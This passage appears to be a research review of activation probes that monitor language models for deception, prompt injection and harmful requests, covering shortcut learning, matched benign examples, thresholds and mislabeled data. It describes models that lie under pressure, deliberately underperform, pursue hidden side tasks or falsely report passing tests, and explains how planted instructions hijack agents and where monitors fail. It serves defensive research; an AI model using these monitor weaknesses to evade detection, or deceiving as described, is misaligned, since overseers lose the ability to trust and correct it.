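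This check still uses labeled examples from the dataset in question. A developer who has those examples could train a probe on them directly, and probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Targeted probes are therefore most useful to a developer who knows what type of deception to expect but has no examples of it.

Natarajan and colleagues tested this situation with synthetic data for each of the sixteen types. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 expected by chance, and beat the generic probe for 12. This supports targeting, but the test was easy because prompts told the model to deceive in the named way, which resembles the probes' training more than a spontaneous lie would. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well.

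The largest gain came on a dataset where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows. The generic probe scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. Because 0.374 is below chance, reversing the generic probe's sign alone would have raised its score to 0.626. One example suggests why the sign was wrong. The generic probe flagged a truthful answer about faulty software from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie. The probe for overt lies correctly did not flag the answer.

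Targeting could reduce false alarms in this way, but an AUROC and a few examples aren't enough to tell by how much. Running all sixteen probes at once would also combine their false alarms, as with Feng and colleagues' union of six guards. The increase would be less than sixteenfold because many of the scores are strongly correlated.

### What the probes respond to instead of lying

The Boeing case suggests that some probes respond to whether an answer fits its instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested for this and two other possible shortcuts. They had three models answer factual questions, both as a normal assistant and as one of fifteen characters who deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. After human review, they kept 8,916 answers.

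In the first test, each answer comes after the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the character's prompt. In the second test, the true and false answers both come after the character's prompt, which removes that clue.

The remaining tests each set truth against one shortcut:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the conversation make the false answer the more probable one.
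- **Persona belief:** the character privately believes the false answer but has no orders to say it.
- **Compliance:** only the false answer obeys an instruction about format. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers either "(13)" or "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for probes with different training data.

| Training data | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
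|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same chat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instruction-pair probe appears to work well when honest answers come with an honest assistant's prompt, but it does slightly worse than chance when they come with the same prompt as the lies. On the compliance test, all but one of the older probes scored below chance, and that one ranked answers backward on other tests.

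The new probe is trained on simple facts, negated facts and questions whose prompt orders the model to answer wrongly. For those questions, the training data includes both false answers that follow the order and true answers that disobey it, and each is labeled only by whether it is true. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the probe's perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, since they designed the data to remove those shortcuts. The 0.976 score is stronger evidence, because the probe never trained on the characters.

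Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" passed all three shortcut tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt. The new probe was also trained and tested only on brief answers to factual questions, so its scores don't measure how often it would flag a harmless story or a long coding session.

### Attempts at better transfer

Another approach keeps the training data and restricts what the probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) describe activations by their principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. They trained probes on role-play with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception.

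| Components available to the probe | Hiding insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components chosen with labeled test data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The bottom row shows that role-play data contain a signal that transfers, but finding it took labels from the new dataset, which wouldn't be available when monitoring for an unfamiliar kind of lie. The language model didn't use those labels, and instead read the training examples at either end of each component and rated how general the contrast seemed. This closed 78% of the gap to the bottom row in one case and 25% in the other.

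Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, avoid labeled lies altogether. A model answers the same questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. The difference between the groups' mean activations gives a direction:

d = mean(deceptive characters) − mean(honest characters)

On two small Llama models, this direction detected some deception in unseen datasets. Probes restricted to three components of the characters' activations also transferred better than ordinary probes between most pairs of datasets.

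Al Zami and colleagues tried the method on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, adding characters who deny or admit knowledge. On Llama 3.3 70B, the direction had an average AUROC of 0.916, while probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.732 on the others. But a probe trained on all the other datasets together nearly matched the direction, scoring 0.915 compared with 0.917, when they left out the dataset about denying knowledge. Variety in the training data therefore gave nearly all of the benefit on that model. On Qwen2.5 72B, the direction scored 0.453, worse than the 0.559 for single-dataset probes.

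Some results also suggest that the direction isn't specific to lying. With the same dataset left out, a direction made from flatterers and blunt critics, but no liars, did even better on Llama (0.936). When Al Zami and colleagues compared only the Llama answers that read "I do not know the answer.", the character directions separated lies from honest denials no better than the best random directions. On Mistral, the direction from the original characters did slightly better than the random ones (0.784 against 0.755). A direction that contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer beat the random directions on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma.

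Even detectors that generally ranked lies above honest answers had modest recall. With the threshold set separately for each dataset to flag 1% of its honest answers, the character direction caught 47% of the lies on Llama, and an instruction-pair probe at the same layer caught 32%. None of the six detectors compared this way caught half of the lies on any model.

Deception probes have generalized better when trained on more varied text. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on several styles averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had never seen. The paper attributes the collapse to narrow training data rather than the probe design.

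*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses much more varied data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families. In most of them, the assistant gives an honest or deceptive answer, is asked a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and replies honestly or deceptively. All four combinations occur. A confession after a lie counts as benign, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting that the conversation contains a falsehood.

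They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does an ordinary task and sometimes has secret orders to do a harmful one as well. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions. The learning curve was still rising at the full training set. Every smaller set also drew equally on all 28 families, so the curve shows the value of more examples per family. Domain generalization theory suggests that new families would help more, but the curve doesn't test that.

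Long sessions still caused false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask the agent specifically about "a hidden side task" to keep false alarms down on a second benchmark, BashArena. Asking such a specific question requires knowing what to look for. They also set each 1% threshold using the same sessions they tested on. A company would have to set its threshold beforehand, so its false alarm rate could be higher. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

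Giving probes access to more of the model's layers is a less dependable remedy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, trained small neural networks as probes to detect the lies in *Liars' Bench*. The extra layers did not always help on types of lie missing from the training data, though larger probes did.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some directions that track truth in general and others that track it in only one domain. This would explain the mixed results, because how well a probe transfers would depend on which directions it learned. In the paper's experiments, a measure of similarity between two probes' directions predicted transfer almost perfectly. But to use this measure on a new kind of lie, a developer would first need a probe for that kind.

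### New lies or new honest behavior

A probe can fail on a new dataset because the lies score too low or because the honest answers score too high. Suppose that lies scored around 8 in training and honest answers around 2. If both score 2 on the new data, the probe misses the lies. If both score 8, it flags everyone. The AUROC is 0.5 either way. The studies differ in how well they separate these cases:

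- **AUROC on new data** mixes the two. This applies to the main results of Natarajan, von Klinski, Mahadik, Yoo and their colleagues, and of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. The balanced accuracy in *Liars' Bench* mixes them too.
- **Recall at a threshold set on ordinary text** measures failure on new lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report it, as does *AgentDecept*.
- **Recall at a threshold set on honest answers from the test data** measures whether lies stand out in their own setting. The strict tests by Al Zami and by Hollinsworth are of this kind, and they hide any rise in false alarms, because the threshold moves with the honest answers.
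- **Alarms on a particular kind of honest behavior** measure benign shift. The evidence here is the fiction and role-play in Parrack and colleagues' work, the odd habits in Taylor's, and the honest denials in Al Zami's.

Deception probes have been tested much more on new lies than on new honest behavior, so we can predict little from the usual tests about how the probes would score the company's code, contracts and stories.

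### Whether the labels are right

All of these figures depend on someone knowing which answers are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that for strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something, researchers lack examples they can label with confidence.

Deceptive behavior can be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned to give wrong answers when the name appears, without any aim of misleading them.

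Role-play is another problem with these tests. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure that supplied five of Natarajan's ten datasets. All the models except Gemma 3 27B rated most groups of these prompts much less plausible than real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. If a model treats a scenario as fiction, its false statements may be no more deceptive than an actor's lines. The insider-trading test has the same problem because it casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

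Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think Gemini's claim to be Qwen may be sincere, in which case a deception detector should not flag it.

Wrong labels can make a detector's scores too low or too high. Suppose 20% of the supposed lies in a test set are really role-play, and a perfect detector of strategic deception correctly scores them like honest answers. Its AUROC would be 0.90 and its recall about 80%. A detector that only recognized the role of a liar could get a perfect score on the same data. The AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 reported by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore show that their probe separates answers labeled deceptive from those labeled honest, but they don't establish whether it would react to a model that deceives for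 reasons of its own.

Researchers also disagree about which responses to label deceptive. Parrack and colleagues treat flagging innocent role-play as a false alarm. Von Klinski and colleagues count the answer of a model playing a flat-earther as a lie, because the normal assistant would answer correctly and a user could be misled. A probe that flagged every role-played character would fail by the first standard but might do well by the second.

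Labeling is easier when a probe targets known falsehoods instead of intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool result. An assistant's claim to have passed tests it never ran would count, because the log contains no test run. A strong language model disagreed with only about 0.74% of their labels. But this target excludes statements that are misleading without being false, and Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive with such statements.

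Even a model trained to lie may not be lying, because it may not believe that what it denies is true. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence of this in existing models of this type, and also finds wrong labels in the Harm Pressure data, the part of *Liars' Bench* that includes the denials of knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues report what may be a similar case. Their probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics and deny it, but 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior. They infer that the model hadn't believed it had the hidden goal. They have some independent evidence for this, but the explanation is also convenient, since it would mean the probe wasn't at fault. Researchers rarely examine labels as closely when a probe succeeds.

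These doubts affect measurements of recall more than measurements of false alarms. Deciding whether a model lied may require a theory of what it believes, but a reviewer can tell that a correct translation of a letter is harmless. Developers could therefore measure how often a deception probe flags ordinary translation, code and fiction without first settling what deception is.

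## How the choice of benign examples changes what a probe learns

A deception probe that flags honest answers has probably learned a real difference between its two training sets, but not the one its developers intended. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on an incidental feature that correlates with the labels in its training data.

A simplified probe shows how much depends on the benign examples. Suppose the assistant's activations contain two independent features. One rises by 2 when the assistant lies, the other rises by 4 when the text is fiction, and both also vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, gives each feature the weight

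w = (mean in deceptive examples − mean in benign examples) / variance within the two sets

and puts the threshold halfway between the two sets' average scores. The table gives average scores for three choices of training data, with the two sets counting equally.

| Training data | Weight on lying | Weight on fiction | Threshold | Lie in fiction | Lie in chat | Honest fiction | Honest chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
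| Lies in fiction, honest chat | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Same, with honest fiction as half of the benign set | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Same, with lies in chat as half of the deceptive set | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the original data, the probe flags honest fiction and misses lies in chat. Adding ten thousand more ordinary chats would not change any of these results. Adding honest fiction, a matched negative, stops the false alarms. But all the deceptive examples are still fiction, so the probe keeps some weight on the fiction feature and would miss about half of the lies in chat. Removing this shortcut completely also requires deceptive examples that aren't fiction.

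### Surface patterns in harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes that flag harmful prompts rely on shortcuts. They trained the probes on activations from seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The benign examples were everyday instructions from Alpaca, and the harmful examples came from one of two collections. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

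On other collections, the paper reports that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. In the detailed results, accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, where the probes flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful prompts, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points, and the probes detected 0% to 43% of the prompts. So the probes mostly failed by missing harmful prompts. One possible reason is that the harmful training prompts were largely questions, whereas Alpaca and the unfamiliar harmful prompts are mostly commands.

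To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes on three models flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. When GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, the false alarm rate on two of the prompt collections fell to 0% to 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

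The probes flagged most of the cleaned prompts even though their content is harmless, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. The reworded prompts are harder to interpret because these probes also called most unfamiliar harmful prompts benign. The lower false alarm rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to label anything phrased in a new way as benign. Rewording the original harmful prompts in the same way would have tested this.

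Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy on familiar data was usually above 95%, so a classifier can score well there without understanding harm. The language models themselves labeled at least 96.5% of prompts correctly when asked directly.

The paper concludes that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because three types of classifier all failed on the cleaned prompts. But all three trained on the same kind of data, with no cleaned prompts among the benign examples, so the experiment can't show whether the fault lies in probing or in the training data.

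An experiment that varied only the training data suggests that the choice of data can cause a probe to fail. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell test prompts from real use. In the usual training data, the test prompts are benchmark questions with a rigid layout and the real ones are casual chat. A probe trained on this data labeled 94.5% of real requests as tests after a language model rewrote them in benchmark format, and it recognized none of the casually phrased test prompts. The same kind of probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose (test or real use) and format (benchmark or casual), mislabeled 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognized all of the casual test prompts.

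That comparison favors the second probe, which had seen examples from all four collections. It may also have learned a new shortcut, because all the real requests came from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts did.

### Planted instructions in six agents

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied the effect of training data in more detail. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent obey the attacker instead of its user. A probe can serve as the first stage of a cascade, screening everything the agent's tools return and passing suspicious items to a slower second check.

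The experiments used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Gao's monitors raised false alarms. It simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel service. The dataset contains about 23,000 runs from each of six open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B. The probe reads the activations just before the agent acts. The label is positive if the agent has just read injected text, whether or not the agent then obeys it.

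In the standard training data, the negatives all come from the same attacked runs as the positives, at moments before the injection arrives or after it has passed. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in their position in the conversation, how much text the agent has just read and how that text is formatted.

To see which of these differences a probe relies on, Kale and Vishwanath built five test cases from the same moment of the same task:

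| Test case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | A formatted message containing the attacker's request | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The tool output with no injection | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The formatted message with a harmless notice inside | No |
| Harmless instruction | A note to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop | No |

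In a check on four of the models, the attacked and clean prompts differed only by the injected text in 85% to 89% of pairs.

### Seven numbers that nearly match the probe

Before testing the probes, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier that has no access to the model or to the words. Its inputs are four numbers describing the position in the conversation, such as the step number and the count of tool outputs so far, and three text lengths. On the standard test, its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00.

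Position alone gave scores of 0.80 to 0.86, and the lengths accounted for the rest of the performance, because an injection usually makes a tool output longer. When the negatives were clean twins, which share the attack's position, the seven numbers gave scores of only 0.65 to 0.75. When the negatives were look-alikes, which are also similar in length, the scores were 0.59 to 0.65.

In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, an earlier study of one web-browsing agent, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) used four numbers to separate clean steps perfectly from steps with injected text, while their probes scored 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version. That difference is zero for every clean step by construction, so no deployed monitor could use it. The 0.998 in the title is the AUC of a probe for malicious banners on screenshots. When Li and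 colleagues replaced each banner's text with gibberish, they found no clear difference between the probe's scores for the original and gibberish banners, though they had only 20 pairs to compare.

These results don't prove that a probe uses the same cues, only that the standard test can't rule it out.

### Separating the data from the classifier

The remedy is to add matched negatives, which are benign examples that closely resemble the attacks. For each formatted attack in the training runs, Kale and Vishwanath added a matching example without the attack and a harmless look-alike. They also added all the other moments from the attack-free runs as negatives, and a plain-text version of each formatted attack as a positive example. The look-alikes used different notices in training and testing, and they did not train any probe on harmless instructions.

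They also changed the classifier from a linear layer trained in small steps to a regularized logistic regression. To separate the effects of the two changes, they also trained the new classifier on the standard data. The table gives the median share of cases flagged across the six models at the default threshold of 0.5.

| Test case | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
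|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar applications** | | | |
| Clean twins | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Plain-text attacks | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| **New applications** | | | |
| Clean twins | 70% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks | 95% | 89% | 58% |

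In familiar applications, about a third of the improvement on clean twins comes from the classifier and two thirds from the data. Nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes comes from the data. The median AUROC for ranking attacks above their clean twins also rose, from 0.87 with the standard probe to 0.92 with the new classifier and 0.98 when the matched data was added. This improvement would not have shown up on the standard test, where all three scored close to 1.00.

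The standard probe's AUROC against clean twins was above 0.5, so it had learned something about injections. But it had also learned where in a conversation injections tend to appear, and at the default threshold this was enough for it to flag most harmless tool outputs in that position.

Part of the matched probe's success in familiar applications could come from another shortcut. AgentDojo reuses one attacker account per application, such as a single bank account number, and the probe may rely on it. Kale and Vishwanath didn't test with fresh accounts. In new applications, which share none of these details, the matched probe still ranked attacks above their twins with a median AUROC of 0.92, but the standard probe did almost as well at 0.90.

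### Which additions remove which shortcut

Kale and Vishwanath then added the new training examples one type at a time, keeping the classifier and layer fixed. The table shows the median share of harmless cases flagged in familiar applications. The first row differs slightly from the earlier results because this test uses the layer chosen for the matched probe.

| Added to the standard data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions |
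|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Plain-text attacks | 64% | 96% | 87% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |
| Everything | 17% | 11% | 33% |

Clean twins remove most of the position shortcut but hardly affect the formatting shortcut, and look-alikes do roughly the reverse. Adding twins lowered false alarms on twins by 35 points, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions lowered them by 12. Both sets come from the same attack-free runs, so the difference is due to matching.

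Adding a small number of twins was enough to reduce false alarms. The standard data contained about 12,500 to 18,600 benign examples per model, while the twins consisted of only 111 to 139 distinct moments, with repeats because several attacks can share one twin. Even when each twin was included just once, which increased the benign data by roughly 1%, the false alarm rate on twins fell from 57% with the standard data alone to 30%.

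Harmless instructions are the best test of benign shift in this study because they appear in no training set. Adding twins and look-alikes to the training data cuts false alarms on these instructions from 85% to 26%. Adding the plain-text attacks as well raises the rate to 33%, presumably because a bare request from an attacker resembles a bare request to a colleague. It also raises recall on plain-text attacks from 92% to 96%.

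The benefit shrinks as harmless text differs more from the training examples. The harmless look-alikes in the training data all used one attack format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other formats, the matched probe flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, compared with 11% in the format it had trained on. Those two formats had appeared only in attacks during training, so they still predicted the attack label. The same classifier trained on the standard data flagged 92%.

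Matching also helps classifiers that read text instead of activations. A classifier that counts words in the latest tool output flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications when trained on the standard data, and 4% when trained on the matched data. Developers of guard models use matching too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a pool of 155,769 benign twins of harmful prompts, meant to stop the guard from reacting to keywords. Kramár and colleagues gave their Gemini probes harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

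### The cost in unfamiliar applications

Kale and Vishwanath tested the probes on new applications by training on two of the four and evaluating on the other two, for all six possible pairs. False alarms stayed low, but the matched probe flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

Much of this loss comes from the threshold. The matched probe's scores are lower overall in new applications, so fewer attacks reach the 0.5 threshold, but it still ranks plain-text attacks above clean twins better than the standard probe does (0.85 against 0.78). A developer could recover some recall by lowering the threshold, though how much depends on the model. With the same classifier and each threshold set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched data raised recall on formatted attacks from 49% to 82% on Gemma-4-31B and from 90% to 96% on Qwen3-8B, but lowered it from 62% to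 54% on Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2.

The results are less favorable with thresholds that a developer could set without labeled attacks. The table shows results for new applications, assuming that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. An attack counts as successful if the agent obeyed it.

| Threshold | Successful attacks caught, standard / matched | All outputs sent to the second check, standard / matched |
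|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 100% / 88% | 29% / 4.1% |
| Flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications | 80% / 82% | 6.0% / 3.7% |
| Flags 1% of normal outputs in the new application | 87% / 74% | 2.3% / 2.1% |

When the threshold is set on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe catches 13 percentage points more of the successful attacks than the matched probe, with almost the same false-alarm rate. Kale and Vishwanath explain that this threshold is so strict that most clean twins score below it, so the position shortcut rarely triggers an alarm, while most successful attacks still score above it. With the threshold from the training applications, however, the standard probe flagged 52% of the harmless messages that look like attacks in new applications, while the matched probe flagged 12%. Matched negatives are therefore most useful to a developer who can't calibrate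 on the new traffic or who expects many of these look-alikes.

Adding a third training application hardly changed these results. The median comparison may also obscure a lot, because some models had fewer than 120 successful attacks. Every run comes from one benchmark whose injections appear at predictable points, so the results, especially the size of the position shortcut, may not carry over to real traffic.

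### More benign examples of the same kind

Developers usually have far more benign examples than matched ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether the surplus helps when there are only 1 to 10 examples of misbehavior. They trained probes to detect spam email, using 1,750 legitimate emails, and to detect dishonest answers, using 340 honest ones. For comparison, they trained the same probes on equal numbers of misbehavior and benign examples.

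| Test | Extra AUROC, 1–10 positives | Extra recall, 1–10 positives | Extra AUROC, 50–150 positives | Extra recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam email | +0.045 | +9.3 points | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +3.4 points | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages (new source) | +0.012 | −3.1 points | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

These are averages over the five best probe designs, with recall measured at a 1% false alarm rate. The extra benign examples clearly help when examples of misbehavior are scarce, but the comparison is with a weak baseline. A balanced set with three spam emails has only three legitimate ones, too few to show how legitimate email varies. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC advantage almost disappears.

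The last row is the most relevant to benign shift. Adding legitimate emails to the training data did not reliably improve email-trained probes on text messages, and recall fell slightly. This agrees with the theory of learning from several sources, in which more examples from one source reveal little about another.

Doubling the positive set with synthetic spam written by a language model raised average recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance declined when synthetic spam made the set 10 or 20 times larger. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's writing style, which would be another shortcut.

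### When more kinds of data help

The same theory predicts that adding new kinds of data should help more than adding examples of old kinds. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this for deception probes by fixing the number of training transcripts and varying how many of their 28 families the transcripts came from. With about 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one often raised AUROC, by up to 0.049. With 39,000, going from 14 families to 28 changed average AUROC by at most 0.005. Adding transcripts, however, improved every type of probe.

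This result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because the theory's prediction depends on how much the families differ. Most of the 28 families share one design, a follow-up question about an earlier answer, so a single family may already contain most of the contrasts the others would add. The test also measured AUROC on agents with secret orders, so it doesn't show whether more families would have reduced false alarms on stories or contracts.

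*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) offers a way to predict when variety will matter. Checkervarty trained probes to detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each of these three properties had four to six kinds of test conversation. For all three, a probe tested on one kind needed only 7 to 17 examples of that kind to make half of its eventual improvement.

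The properties differed in how well one kind substituted for another. With real examples, a probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation had a median AUROC of 0.87 on the other kinds. For following instructions, the figure was 0.59. Checkervarty turns this into a rule of thumb for how many times more data a mixed training set needs than a set of the right kind alone:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

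K is the number of kinds, and T is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others. The multiplier is 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when transfer is no better than guessing (T = 0.5), because each kind then needs its own examples. For following instructions, which has six kinds, the rule gives a multiplier of 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. For high-stakes situations, which have four kinds, the rule gives 1.8, and the measured value was 1.5.

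The estimate is usually right to within a factor of two on real examples, and developers can compute T from their own training data before deployment. However, Checkervarty varied benign and positive examples together, as did Hollinsworth and colleagues, so neither study isolates the effect of adding new kinds of benign behavior while the misbehavior examples stay the same.

### What quantity, variety and matching each contribute

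The evidence is strongest for matching, because Kale and Vishwanath compared matched clean examples with an equal number of other clean examples. Matching determines which differences between the training sets the probe can use. Variety determines how widely the result generalizes, and it helps most when one kind of example transfers poorly to another. Adding more clean examples of kinds already in the training set makes the probe's estimates for those kinds more precise, which helps most when misbehavior examples are scarce.

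For the company that wants to catch false reports about software tests, a good matched negative would be a session at the same point in the same project in which the assistant ran the tests and truthfully reported that they passed. A good look-alike would be an honest report that quotes someone else's false one. Collecting such examples across programming languages and types of task would add variety. None of them would train the probe to score a French contract or a short story, so the company would also need ordinary benign examples of both.

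Matching works only against shortcuts that someone has noticed, as the look-alikes in other formats showed. The engineers can easily look for more by training a classifier on a few simple statistics, such as length, position and word counts. If it separates the company's deceptive examples from its benign ones, the probe could be relying on the same statistics, and the engineers can match the two sets on them before training it again.

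## Evidence from detectors built for deployment

Security researchers tried to catch network intruders with anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like, long before anyone monitored language models. The main alternative, misuse detection, searches traffic for signs of known attacks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that very few anomaly detectors were in routine use despite years of research.

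One of Sommer and Paxson's explanations was the variety of normal traffic. Even on a single network, the volume of data, length of connections and mix of applications can change greatly from hour to hour. Suppose a university's detector has learned the usual size and duration of a session. If a physicist then sends a large dataset abroad overnight for the first time, the detector raises an alarm. The session is unusual but isn't an attack, and an analyst has to spend time finding that out. Sommer and Paxson contrasted this with product recommendations, where a machine-learning system's mistakes do little harm.

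Lecture slides from Stanford list the paper's advice: narrow the system's scope, prefer classification to outlier detection, aggregate measurements over suitable intervals, process the alerts further, and give analysts information that speeds up their checks. Three language model monitors from 2026 follow much of this advice, though their developers may not have had the paper in mind. The monitors from Google DeepMind and Reflection AI look only for misuse in hacking, and Anthropic's looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three use supervised detectors and combine scores over many tokens.

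### The benign data behind Google's probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to flag when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The table shows where they used each kind of data.

| Data | Training | Setting the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
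| Very long harmless coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Very long attacks | No | No | Yes |

They kept two further sets of disguised attacks for the test alone. No prompt appears in more than one column.

The everyday prompts also differ between columns. User traffic for training came from one Google product, and user traffic for the other two columns came from another. The researchers set thresholds only on prompts unrelated to coding, then tested only on coding prompts. This shift in benign data is mild, because the collection mixes code with chat and the probes were probably trained on some ordinary code. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of the short coding prompts.

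The detector flagged 6.7% of the short security questions (10 of 149) and 11.5% of the multi-turn security conversations (7 of 61), roughly 10 and 16 times the rate for everyday prompts. These percentages are imprecise because the samples are small. Still, security questions were much harder for the detector than everyday prompts, even though its training data included harmless security questions. Someone who defends networks for a living would see rates close to these, which an average over all users would hide.

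Kramár and colleagues accept this tradeoff openly. They compare detectors by a weighted error:

weighted error = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each e is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security prompts. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore adds as much to the weighted error as ten points of missed attacks, which makes sense when attacks are rare. The researchers used the same formula to set each threshold, but they had only ordinary prompts and short attacks at that stage, so the weight of 2 affected only how they ranked the finished probes.

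### Four ways to pool token scores

A probe produces a score for every token and has to pool these into one score for the prompt. Let sⱼ be the score of token j in a prompt of n tokens. Some probes also learn a number aⱼ that measures how much attention the token deserves. Kramár and colleagues compare four main ways of pooling:

- **Mean:** (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- **Attention:** Σ exp(aⱼ)·sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ), with both sums over the whole prompt
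- **Maximum:** the largest sⱼ
- **Rolling window:** the attention formula for every run of ten consecutive tokens, then the largest result

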